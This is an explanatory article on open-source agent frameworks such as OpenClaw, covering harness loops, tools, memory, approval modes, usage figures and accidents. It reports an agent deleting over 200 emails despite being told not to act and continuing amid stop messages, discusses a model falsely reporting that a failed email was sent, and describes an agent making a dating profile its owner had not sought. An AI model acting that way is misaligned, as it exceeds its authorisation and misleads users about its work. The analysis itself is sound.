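# Open-source autonomous agent frameworks and their relation to frontier labs

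## What an agent framework is and how it differs from a model

An open-source agent framework is free software that lets a language model act on a computer. The model can read and write files, run programs and send messages, continuing from one step to the next until a job ends. The best-known framework is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People talk to it through messaging services such as Telegram and Discord, and anyone may copy and change its code. Most users rent the model from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The labs also sell their own agents, so they both supply the open projects and compete with them.

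### Models, tokens and tool calls

By itself, a language model only turns text into text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. The context is everything the model reads in one call, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier steps. Engineers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and the labs charge by the token. A program reaches a lab's model through an API (application programming interface), a metered connection over the internet. The reply can include a count of the tokens read and written, which *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of agents, uses to track what an agent consumes.

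A model cannot open a mailbox by itself. It can return a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies how to use it, but an ordinary program must carry out the request. In an example from the OpenClaw project, a user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find the answer and send it. The program sends the model this request and a list of the available tools, and the model returns a call to search the mailbox. The program runs the search, adds the receipt to the context and calls the model again. This time the model returns a call to message the brother. The program sends the message and calls the model a third time with the result. The model returns a plain sentence with no tool call, and the run ends.

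Each of those calls includes all the text that came before it, so the model rereads earlier text every time. If a task starts with 5,000 tokens of context and each step adds 1,000, the model will have read 95,000 tokens by the end of the tenth call, of which only 14,000 are distinct.

### Harness, agent and framework

The harness is the program that assembles the context and carries out the tool calls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses and defined an agent as a model plus a harness. The core of a harness is a loop of the kind just described. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) surveyed 70 agent projects and classed 41 of them, including OpenClaw, as simple loops.

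*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for software to count as a harness. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation during the task. Without this loop, the system would answer once and stop. It must give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, since otherwise the model could only produce text. It must manage what enters and leaves the context. Finally, it must have at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

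Macedo's condition on context is the doubtful one. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, keeps its whole history, so it would seem to fail Macedo's test. Yet Barbaste and colleagues include it among their eleven harnesses, and its reported scores on a standard software-repair benchmark fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. It is better to use the term more loosely, so that a harness is the running code around the model that assembles its input and carries out its requests, however crudely.

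A framework is the broader software project that people use to build or run agents, including its tools, memory, extensions and settings. Anyone can download the OpenClaw framework. A user creates a particular OpenClaw agent by installing the software, picking a model and connecting some accounts. The harness is the part that runs between that model and those accounts.

A first-party agent is an agent product made by the company that trains the model inside it. One example is Anthropic's Claude Code. Macedo reports that Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

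### Three kinds of framework

The oldest kind of framework is the library for developers, such as LangChain, which appeared in October 2022, and CrewAI, which appeared in December 2023. A programmer has to write an application that imports the library and uses its parts to define agents, give them tools and pass work between them. In CrewAI, a "crew" is a group of agents, each with a role and a goal.

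Coding agents such as OpenHands, OpenCode, pi and goose are finished programs. A person typically starts one in a project folder and describes a change. The agent then reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and stops when the task is over.

Always-on personal agents stay running between tasks, on the user's own machine or a rented server. Examples include OpenClaw, Hermes Agent from the company Nous Research, and NanoClaw, which confines its agent to a container, a walled-off compartment of the operating system. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 such projects, including one for Android phones and several for microcontrollers. According to the paper, OpenClaw-like agents combine four properties: they take in content from untrusted sources, continue tasks by themselves where other software would only recommend an action, accept extensions, and often have access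 to files, passwords and the operating system. Coding agents share some of these properties, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) leaves them out of its security analysis because their environments and privileges are more tightly controlled.

Barbaste and colleagues reserve the word "framework" for libraries. They write that a developer imports a framework to build an agent but works inside a harness. As evidence that the two are separate, they report that none of the harnesses they examined, about four million lines of code in total, imports LangChain or any similar library. Even Google's coding agent does not use Google's own framework. The study did not sample companies that use libraries for internal software, so it is weaker evidence about them than about coding harnesses. The divide is also closing, as LangChain now ships its own harness, Deep Agents, and several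 harnesses have become libraries that other programs can import.

Personal agents and coding agents also overlap. OpenClaw is the best-known personal agent, but its default agent is pi, a coding agent, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). Barbaste and colleagues' study includes Hermes among the coding harnesses, though many people use it as an assistant. The three kinds describe how people use a project more than what it contains.

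### Open code and open weights

"Open" can refer to the harness or to the model, and either can be open without the other. A harness is open source if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. A model is open-weight if people can download its trained parameters and run it without its maker's servers.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-source harness** | OpenClaw running Claude | OpenClaw running a downloaded model |
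| **Closed harness** | Claude Code running Claude | Cursor running DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey, excluded the commercial code editor Cursor because outsiders could not inspect its agent's code. But in 2025, Cursor users could choose DeepSeek's R1, a model that anyone can download.

OpenAI's Codex command-line tool shows that a lab's own agent can be open source. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, unlike Claude Code (Willison, 2025, *openai/codex*), and Brethof AI's *Codex review* still listed that licence in October 2026. OpenAI's *Open source* page lists the code editor extension and the web version as not open source, although all three use the same harness (Chen, 2026, *Unlocking the Codex harness*). *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) gives OpenAI's position that the harness is open, while "model access and managed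 services remain separate".

So Codex running a GPT model is both an open-source harness, because of its licence, and a first-party agent, because OpenAI trained the model. The newsletter writer rickhigh found in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* that Codex can also run local models through programs such as Ollama, provided they accept requests in OpenAI's format. Codex with another company's downloaded model is no longer a first-party agent, even though the harness is unchanged. DeepSeek designed its own harness, published in 2026, for this kind of substitution from the start by making every capability, including the model, a replaceable plugin.

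Claude Code, by contrast, is not open source, because Anthropic granted nobody the right to reuse its code. The code became readable through an accidental leak, and Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulating copy.

OpenClaw running on Claude is an open-source harness around a closed model. It is not a first-party agent, because Anthropic trains the model but does not make OpenClaw. This arrangement is ordinary, and in August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The harness is on the user's own machine, but everything the model reads travels to a server that Anthropic or one of its partners controls, so the agent is only partly "local", as people often call it. If Anthropic cuts off access, the agent stops working until the user finds another model.

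If the user switches the same installation to a downloaded model, the harness changes very little. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each provider, and *AgentDecarbonizer* describes the rest of the software as largely independent of the model. The files, tools, instructions and connected accounts stay the same. But the text no longer has to leave the user's hardware, no lab can withdraw the model, and the quality of the work may be quite different. If an agent is a model plus a harness, this is a new agent built from the same framework, so a report of what "OpenClaw" did is incomplete unless it names the model.

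### What "autonomous" means

Developers and journalists apply the word "autonomous" to everything from a code editor to a program that runs for weeks. The word becomes useful when it refers to things we can count or list.

Agents differ in who starts the work. A person nearly always starts a coding agent by typing a request. A personal agent can also start from a timer, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat, or from an event. For example, the OpenClaw project suggests having an agent watch an inbox for emails from the children's school and send a message when homework is due. Once the user has set this up, each run starts without them. This difference is measured by the share of runs that no human message triggered.

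Another is the number of tool calls the harness carries out between human approvals. That number is one if the harness requires approval for every command, and is limited only by the length of the task if it never requires approval.

The last is which files, networks and accounts the agent may access, and whether it may change them or only read them. A sandbox, a restricted environment around the program, enforces these limits even when the model returns a request that exceeds them.

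These measures can vary independently. Codex, as rickhigh explains, has one setting for when it asks for approval and another for what it can access. The approval setting ranges from asking about anything untrusted to never asking. The sandbox setting allows reading only, writing within the project folder, or full access to the machine. An agent set to "never" and "read-only" can work through a hundred steps unattended but can't change anything on the disk. If an agent has full access but asks often, its safety depends on whether the person reads the questions before clicking.

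An always-on personal agent can score high on all three. It starts work by itself, carries out several steps, and has access to the user's email and messaging accounts. OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default. These scores don't measure how capable the agent is. A weak model that runs on a timer with full access to a laptop is highly autonomous in this sense, though running one is probably a bad idea.

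### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw 2.0

The first wave of agent frameworks came in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, took a goal from the user and called the model repeatedly to plan and carry out steps towards it. BabyAGI, a short script by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. It used one prompt to carry out the top task, another to write new tasks based on the result, and a third to reorder the list. Both drew a lot of attention but finished few real jobs. The standard GPT-4 of the time could read only about 8,000 tokens at once, so it soon lost access to early steps, and the API did not yet have a proper format for tool calls. Small errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it completes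 the task about 78% of the time.

The main change was in the models. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, longer contexts and better tool use later let agents work for long stretches with little help. Programming came first, partly because an agent can check code by running it. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. By that November, when Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw under another name, a hobbyist could connect a capable model to a messaging app and leave it running. By March 2, 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark.

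Version 2.0 followed on August 30, 2026. According to the OpenClaw project, 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time, and it contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. It rebuilt the browser app and added sessions that several people can share. To make installation easier, the new installer first checks the user's computer for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, API key, or local model.

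## How an open-source agent works, step by step

An OpenClaw installation consists mainly of a background program, called the Gateway, and a folder of text files. The Gateway connects the user's chat apps to a model and carries out the model's tool calls. The files hold the agent's instructions, personality and notes. Users can change much of an agent's behaviour by editing these files, but the model can fail to follow rules written in them, so reliably preventing an action requires code.

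### The agent loop

A simplified version of the loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
context = standing instructions + workspace files + list of skills
          + conversation so far + new message

repeat:
    reply = model(context, available tools)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        send reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the request is valid and the settings allow it:
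            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = an error message
        add result to context
    if the user has pressed Stop or time has run out:
        stop
```

OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes how the harness handles tool calls. Before running a tool, the harness checks the model's request against the tool's schema, a formal list of the fields it accepts and their types. Models sometimes write a tool call as ordinary text instead of using the proper format. The harness doesn't run such text, but it can ask the model once to resend the request properly. If the model repeats the mistake, the user sees an error.

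A run ends when the model gives a plain reply or uses a messaging tool to send its final answer to the conversation where the request came from. If there is nothing worth reporting, the model can return the single word NO_REPLY, and the user gets no message. OpenClaw treats an empty reply as a failure and, if retries don't help, tells the user that no answer came back.

By default, a model has 48 hours for each attempt at a task, and a fallback model, if the user has chosen one, gets another 48. A shorter timer cancels a request when a cloud model sends nothing for two minutes. These limits catch stalled connections and programs that hang, but they would do little to stop an agent that keeps doing the wrong thing.

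*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate ways of working, including one in which the agent writes a complete plan before it starts. The loop in OpenClaw's documentation has no separate planning stage. A model can write a plan, and an experimental tool lets it keep a checklist, but the harness runs the same cycle either way.

### The Gateway and its sessions

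According to Wang and colleagues, the Gateway receives messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and other services and converts them into one internal format. It also checks where each message came from and assigns it to a session, a continuing conversation with its own stored history.

One Gateway can serve several agents. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests one agent for the user's private messages, with access to the calendar, and another for a team's support channel, with access to product documentation. A stranger in the support channel then can't see the user's appointments, as long as the support agent has no tool for reading them.

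The Gateway runs one task at a time within a session. Otherwise, two runs could both try to move the same meeting, each working from a history that lacked the other's actions. OpenClaw also gives each run a claim on the session's history and rejects writes from an older run after a newer one has taken over.

The Gateway can also run commands on other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes. For example, a Gateway on a rented server can run a command on the user's Mac through a companion app.

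### What the model reads

For every run, OpenClaw assembles a system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. Much of it is the same for all users. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists sections on how to use the tools, on continuing until the job is done or blocked, and on not seeking power or evading oversight. The rest comes from the workspace, the agent's own folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes the files in it:

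| File | Contents | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| **AGENTS.md** | Operating instructions and notes about local tools | Every session |
| **SOUL.md** | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| **IDENTITY.md** | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji | Every session |
| **USER.md** | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
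| **MEMORY.md** | Lasting facts and decisions | Private main conversation only |
| **memory/2026-12-08.md** | Notes from one day | Mostly when the model looks for them |
| **BOOTSTRAP.md** | A script for the agent's first conversation | Once, before the agent deletes it |

Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out that the harness puts the text of SOUL.md into the context before the model starts, so the agent doesn't choose to open it. But the agent can edit files like this one. If a user writes "stop using emoji", the agent can add that to its instructions, and it will apply in later conversations too.

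OpenClaw shortens any file over 20,000 characters and by default limits all files combined to 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens. If the instructions exceed that limit, the model may not receive one that would have prevented a mistake.

The system prompt includes the user's time zone but not the current time. Model servers can reuse their earlier computation on the opening part of a context as long as the text stays identical, and including the time would change that text on every call. The model therefore has to call a tool to get the time.

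The documentation describes the safety text in the prompt as advice and directs users to approvals, sandboxing and tool settings for enforcement. Similarly, the notes on tools in AGENTS.md don't add or remove any tools. The file tools start in the workspace folder, but they can reach the rest of the disk unless the user turns on the sandbox.

### Tools and outside connections

OpenClaw's built-in tools read and write files, run shell commands, control a web browser, send messages, search the agent's notes and schedule later work. The shell tool is the most general because a command can start almost any program on the machine.

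Other tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside services that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server connects the agent to a service such as a calendar. The server sends the harness a list of its tools, with a description and a schema for each, and the harness adds them to the list the model reads. When the model requests one of these tools, the harness passes the request to the server and adds the result to the context. The calendar's developer doesn't have to write a separate connection for every agent framework, and an agent can use the calendar without any change to the model.

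### Skills

A skill teaches the model how to do a kind of task with tools it already has. It might explain a mail program's commands or how a company prepares its invoices. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description followed by instructions in plain language, according to OpenClaw's *Skills* (2026). The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

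OpenClaw gives the model a list with the name, description and location of each skill instead of putting all these instructions into the context. The model opens a skill's SKILL.md file when a task calls for it. The harness leaves out skills that can't work on the machine, for instance because a required program is missing. Each entry also includes a code calculated from the skill's contents. If the code has changed since an earlier turn, the prompt tells the model to read the file again.

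When two skills have the same name, OpenClaw chooses between them by location. According to its documentation, skills in the agent's own workspace come first, followed by the project's skills, the user's personal skills, skills that OpenClaw manages, skills that came with the installation, and finally any extra folders the user has listed. A user can therefore fix a faulty built-in skill by putting a better version in the workspace, where updates to OpenClaw won't overwrite it. A malicious skill can also replace a good one with the same name if it is higher in this order.

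### Memory

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to supply whatever the agent needs to remember. A template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes the line "You wake up fresh each session," addressed to the agent, and then describes the files as the agent's continuity.

OpenClaw recommends keeping MEMORY.md short and putting details in the daily notes, which the model can look up with a search tool. It loads MEMORY.md only in the main private conversation. If it loaded the file in a group chat, the model might repeat something the user had told it in confidence.

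Wang and colleagues write instead that agents of this kind typically keep their working memory in Redis, a fast temporary database, and their long-term memory in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning. OpenClaw's documentation describes memory kept in Markdown files, with conversation histories and a search index in SQLite, a small database stored as a file on the user's disk. The documentation is the better guide to a standard installation. Because the memory is in Markdown, a user who finds a false statement in MEMORY.md can delete the line.

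When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary. The summary can omit an instruction that the user mentioned only in passing, such as "never email clients before nine". The harness puts parts of AGENTS.md back into the context after compaction, so that file is a safer place for lasting rules.

### Approval settings

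OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes for shell commands. In "deny" mode the harness blocks all of them. In "allowlist" mode it runs only commands on a list. In "ask" mode it runs the listed commands and asks the user about any others. In "auto" mode an automatic reviewer looks at unlisted commands first, and can allow a command once, refuse it with a reason, or pass the question to the user. In "full" mode the harness runs everything without asking.

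The default is "full" for commands on the user's own machine, so a user who has not changed the settings will see no approval prompts. Commands inside a sandbox default to "deny".

For users who do want approval prompts, OpenClaw handles them fairly carefully. If someone changes a script after the user approves it but before it runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. If nobody answers a prompt, OpenClaw refuses by default. When the user chooses "always allow", the permission covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder.

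Permissions for MCP tools are broader. When OpenClaw uses OpenAI's Codex to run the agent, a user can permanently allow one tool on one server, but the permission covers any arguments. A user who grants it when the agent asks to move a dentist appointment also allows the agent to move any other event in the calendar. OpenClaw presents approvals as a way to reduce accidents, and even a careful approval depends on the user understanding the request.

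### Moving a meeting

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a user named Sam writes to the agent on Telegram, "Move my Thursday call with Priya to Friday afternoon and let her know." Sam has connected a calendar through an MCP server and installed a skill for a command-line mail program. Shell commands are in "ask" mode. With a capable model, the run might take six calls:

| Call | What is new in the context | What the model returns |
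|---|---|---|
| **1** | System prompt, workspace files, lists of tools and skills, recent conversation, Sam's message | A request for the current date and time |
| **2** | Tuesday, December 8, 10:14 | A request for Thursday's and Friday's events |
| **3** | A call with Priya on Thursday at 15:00, with her email address, and a dentist appointment on Friday at 14:00 | A request to move the call to Friday at 15:30 |
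| **4** | The calendar's confirmation | A request to read the mail skill |
| **5** | The skill's instructions | A shell command that emails Priya the new time |
| **6** | The mail program's confirmation | A sentence telling Sam that the call has moved and Priya knows, with no tool call |

Each call includes everything from the rows above it. After the sixth, the harness sends the sentence to Telegram and the run ends.

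Sam made most of the user's decisions before writing the message, by connecting the accounts, choosing the approval mode and perhaps noting in USER.md that Friday meetings should end by four. The message didn't specify a time, so the model chose 15:30. It had read only Sam's calendar, so the new time may not suit Priya. Another model might have asked Sam first, or suggested two times to Priya. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to confirm "destructive or irreversible actions the user didn't ask for", but Sam asked for this one, so the model decides whether to check first.

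The harness decides whether each request can go ahead. At call 5, it pauses and shows Sam the command, including the text of the email, and Sam can refuse. It doesn't pause for the calendar change at call 3 because the "ask" mode covers only shell commands, though Sam might easily assume it covers calendar changes too.

The harness can check that a request contains a valid date, but not whether the model has picked the right meeting, because nothing in the code represents what Sam meant. If Sam has calls with two people named Priya on Thursday, a request to move either one passes the same checks.

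Sam might also write "make it Monday instead" while the agent is still working. OpenClaw has several settings for this. With "steer", the new message joins the current run, perhaps in time to change the email. With "followup", the agent finishes telling Priya about Friday and then starts a new run, so she gets two emails. "Collect" combines several waiting messages into one later run, and "interrupt" stops the current run. Interrupting doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as changing the calendar.

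If the mail program doesn't answer in time, the email may or may not have gone out. OpenClaw reports the outcome as unknown and advises checking the current state before trying again. Repeating the calendar change would be harmless, since the call would still be at 15:30, but repeating the email could send Priya a second copy, and repeating a payment could transfer the money twice.

In a worse case, the email fails and the model still tells Sam that Priya knows. OpenClaw has a warning for failed tools, but shows it only if the run would otherwise leave the user without a reply. The model's false sentence counts as a reply, so the warning doesn't appear. The failure is still in the stored history, but Sam would have to look for it. OpenClaw has a related safeguard for when the model uses its tools and then stops without writing an answer. The harness calls the model once more, without tools,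 and instructs it to report the failure if a tool has failed and no retry has succeeded. This safeguard doesn't check the answers that the model does write.

### Heartbeats and scheduled jobs

Sam might add, "Tell me if she hasn't replied by noon tomorrow." The model can't wait until noon because it does nothing between calls. The system prompt includes an instruction to create a scheduled job instead of leaving a command running just to wait. The scheduler is part of the Gateway, not the model, as OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains, and it saves its jobs so that they survive a restart. At noon the Gateway starts a new run with the job's instructions, and the model checks the mail. According to OpenClaw's *Automations*, a job can deliver its result to a chat, to another program over the web, or nowhere.

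Heartbeats began as a separate mechanism for more open-ended checks. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the earlier design, in which the Gateway woke the agent in its main conversation every 30 minutes, or every hour for users who logged in through Anthropic. The user could put a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, with entries such as "look for urgent email".

The project has since merged heartbeats into the ordinary scheduler, so many guides to OpenClaw are now out of date on this point. The software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md while running. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up OpenClaw for the first time creates one job, named "Proactive check", for a single agent. The job normally runs every 30 minutes when the agent is idle and sends anything important to the owner in a private message. The checklist is now in a short private note attached to the job, which the agent can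 update during a run. The user can limit the job to certain hours or delete it, and OpenClaw won't recreate it once deleted. Other agents have no such job unless someone creates one.

The new mechanism doesn't suppress repeated alerts as the old one did. After an upgrade, an agent may mention the same unanswered email several times unless it has instructions not to.

An agent can unexpectedly tell a user that a flight has changed because a timer goes off and the harness calls the model, which reads a checklist and an inbox and returns a message. The agent had not been thinking about the trip, although it can look that way. At most checks there is nothing to report, and the model returns NO_REPLY. Without a limit on the hours when checks run, there can be up to 48 a day, and the user pays for each one if the model is metered.

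### Sub-agents

An agent can start another agent to do part of a task. The model calls a tool named sessions_spawn with a description of the work, and the Gateway opens a new session with its own context. The Gateway returns the result when the work is finished, so the first agent doesn't have to keep checking.

Sub-agents mainly help by keeping the main conversation's context smaller. If a job needs twenty web searches that each return 1,000 tokens, doing them in the main conversation adds 20,000 tokens, which the model has to process again on every later call. A sub-agent can do the searches and return a few hundred tokens of findings.

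To keep the sub-agent's context small, OpenClaw gives it AGENTS.md and notes on local tools but leaves out SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md. This can cause mistakes. If Sam asks for a restaurant for lunch with Priya and is listed as vegetarian in USER.md, a sub-agent looking for restaurants won't have that information unless the first agent includes it in the task description. And since the first agent reads only the result, it may not notice the mistake.

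### A lab's harness inside OpenClaw

A user can have OpenClaw hand the loop to OpenAI's Codex instead of running it itself. Codex then manages the connection to the model and determines when a turn is complete, while OpenClaw still provides the chat connections, the schedule and the workspace. Codex finds AGENTS.md by its own method, and OpenClaw passes along SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md and USER.md as additional instructions. OpenClaw usually leaves out the text of MEMORY.md and gives the model instructions for searching it instead.

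OpenClaw can also start Claude Code and use it in a similar way. Claude Code then executes the shell commands, while OpenClaw applies its own approval rules through hooks, which are points where one program lets another inspect or block an action. According to OpenClaw, checking commands this way doesn't put them in its sandbox.

In these arrangements, the open-source project supplies the outer layers, and a lab supplies both the model and the innermost loop. Two agents with the same OpenClaw version, workspace and model can behave differently if one uses OpenClaw's loop and the other uses Codex's, so a bug report needs to name the harness as well as the model.

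### How Hermes Agent and NanoClaw differ

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, puts more emphasis on having the agent write its own skills. The user types /learn and names a source, such as a folder of code or a web page. The agent reads the source with its ordinary tools and writes a SKILL.md file. Nous Research's *Skills System* sets rules for these files, including a 60-character limit on the description, a standard order of sections and a ban on invented commands. Later sessions can use the skill without rereading the source.

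OpenClaw's agents can write skills too, since they can edit files in their workspace. Hermes adds a ready-made procedure with a standard format. The method's weakness is that the rule against invented commands is an instruction to the same model that might invent them. If the model misreads a manual, it saves the error in the skill and may repeat it every time it uses the skill. A careful user would test a new skill on something unimportant first.

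Hermes also keeps heartbeats separate from scheduled jobs. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat sends a prompt into the current conversation at set intervals, but only when the agent is idle. The model receives it as an ordinary user message, with the whole discussion above it. Each conversation can have only one heartbeat. Scheduled jobs have no such limit, and each run starts in a new session without the earlier discussion. A heartbeat therefore suits a request like "keep an eye on this while we work" better than a scheduled job does. OpenClaw offers much the same choice within one scheduler, where a job can run in an existing conversation or a separate one.

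NanoClaw differs more in how it limits the damage an agent can do. It runs the agent in a container, where the agent can reach only the folders the user has shared with it. If the model returns a command that deletes every file it can find, files outside those folders are unaffected. OpenClaw can also use containers, but the user has to turn them on.

NanoClaw also has a deliberately small code base, so one programmer can realistically read the whole harness before trusting it with an email account. OpenClaw's code has special rules for timeouts, duplicate replies, interrupted runs and many other problems. Those rules probably make it more dependable in daily use, but they make it much harder for one person to review.

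Neither a container nor a short program would help much with Sam's request, because an agent that moves meetings and sends email needs access to the calendar and mail account wherever it runs. It can still email the wrong Priya from inside a container.

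## What people use these agents for, and what goes wrong without an attacker

Most of the evidence about what people do with open-source agents is anecdotal. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described OpenClaw's first weeks of popularity. Users had it organise schedules, monitor coding sessions and post to websites and newsletters, and hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to run it on that the computers sold out. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* retells more striking stories. One agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car while its owner slept, and another, called Felix, reportedly earned over $100,000 from content, research and business development. Such successes evidently happen, but people seldom post about their agents' failures. The standard setup is also more limited than these stories suggest. According to *Trust and Task Completion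 in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw's default email trigger summarises new mail for the user and never replies to it.

Small businesses and freelancers reportedly use OpenClaw to research sales prospects, check their websites and update customer records, but the reports include no numbers. The main source on larger companies is OpenClaw's announcement of the non-profit foundation that now looks after the project. The announcement lists Siemens, Synopsys, Cadence and Dassault Systèmes as building engineering agents on NemoClaw, an Nvidia package that combines OpenClaw with open-weight models and a security layer. Microsoft used OpenClaw's technology in Scout, an always-on agent for businesses. An announcement about partners is weak evidence of daily use, and "building" could mean anything from running a trial to using the agents throughout a department.

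In China, Tencent announced a set of OpenClaw products that work with the messaging app WeChat, and developers adapted the software to DeepSeek's models. The cities of Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) per project, according to the software vendor Panto, while the national government restricted OpenClaw in state agencies. Companies and city governments evidently expected demand, but this evidence doesn't show how many people use the products.

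The best study of actual users is *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. A language model picked out first-person accounts and labelled what the writer cared about (such as cost or control), which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. The main analysis covers 73,093 posts.

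People were mostly content with what the agent could do by itself. The writer's wish was met in 77.3% of posts about autonomous operation, compared with 42.8% of posts about equitable access and 35.3% of posts about how the agent accounts for the resources it uses, the lowest figure for any of the 18 parts of the system. It was met in only 10.7% of posts that reported exposure to some risk, partly because people who write about a risk are usually complaining. Reddit users who post about OpenClaw are probably keener and more technical than most users. The study also sorted posts by values, so it doesn't show how many people use the agent for email and how many for code.

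### What the popularity figures count

OpenClaw had more than 370,000 GitHub stars by August 2026, according to Ma and colleagues. Stars measure attention rather than use. Someone who stars a project may never have installed it, and the star stays after they stop using it. The Linux Foundation warns that star counts "can be artificially inflated". The counts also exclude users who never visit GitHub, probably including most non-programmers. Attention seems to have levelled off, since Panto had already counted 369,000 stars in early May.

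Downloads are a closer measure of use. OpenClaw is available through npm, a public library of software packages, and the security company Snyk listed 1,598,993 weekly downloads in the spring of 2026. Some months later, the newsletter The AI Corner wrote that 4.7 million "people" had downloaded it in one week. But Amplifying's *npm downloads* explains that npm counts installs, not people, and one automated testing system can fetch a package thousands of times. In early May 2026, daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back within a week, a pattern that new users are unlikely to have caused.

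Updates also inflate the download total. By May 5, OpenClaw had published 136 releases in about 23 weeks, so one person who installed every release would account for almost six downloads a week. But npm doesn't count copies that people install by other routes, which affects comparisons between projects. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists 10.9 million weekly downloads for Codex, 8.2 million for Claude Code, 1.5 million for OpenCode and 1.1 million for pi. Anthropic prefers that people install Claude Code without npm, so Claude Code's real lead over OpenCode and pi is probably larger.

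In its announcement, the Foundation claims "4.5 million new claws being born every week" but doesn't define a claw. The number is close to the 4.7 million weekly downloads that The AI Corner reported, so it is most likely a count of downloads. It can't plausibly be a count of new users, because OpenClaw would then gain 58 million every three months. The announcement gives no figure for active users.

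Panto also reports that security researchers found about 40,000 running OpenClaw installations they could reach from the public internet. The count excludes installations behind a home router or firewall, where a careful owner would keep them, and may include forgotten tests that are still running. It therefore reflects how careless owners are as well as how popular OpenClaw is. Together, the figures are consistent with anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million regular users.

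### What counts as an accident

An accident here means harm that an agent causes when nobody has attacked it and its user means no harm. The victim can be the user or somebody else, and the user may have been careless. It is an accident if Sam's agent emails the wrong Priya, an attack if the agent follows hidden instructions in an email from a stranger, and misuse if Sam tells the agent to harass Priya.

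An accident usually has more than one cause. The model requests an action it shouldn't, the harness carries it out, and the user's settings allow it. The blame is divided differently in three well-known cases from February 2026, and it is uncertain whether an accident happened in one of them.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). Her OpenClaw agent had done well on a test inbox for weeks, so she connected it to her real one (TechBriefly, 2026). She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," but it deleted more than 200 emails.

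A screenshot that Willison described shows the agent running one deletion command after another, with comments such as "Nuclear option", while Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac Mini and killed the processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction.

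Yue had authorised the agent only to read her inbox and make suggestions, but it deleted emails. The harness failed first, because it discarded the only copy of that restriction. The model was also partly at fault for deleting emails when asked for suggestions, though a bad summary could have made the request look like an instruction to delete them. The screenshot does not show whether her stop messages reached the model during the run and it continued anyway, or whether the harness queued them until the run ended.

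The user's settings would have been the easiest thing to change. The deletions ran as shell commands, so OpenClaw's "ask" mode could have shown Yue each unlisted command before it ran. A read-only connection to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions entirely. Yue works in AI safety and still relied on a chat instruction, so it would be unwise to expect more caution from other users.

### The dating profile

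Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his new agent to join platforms including Moltbook, a social network for agents, because he "wanted to explore its capabilities". The agent then made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for dates for their owners, and began screening candidates, the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026). Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

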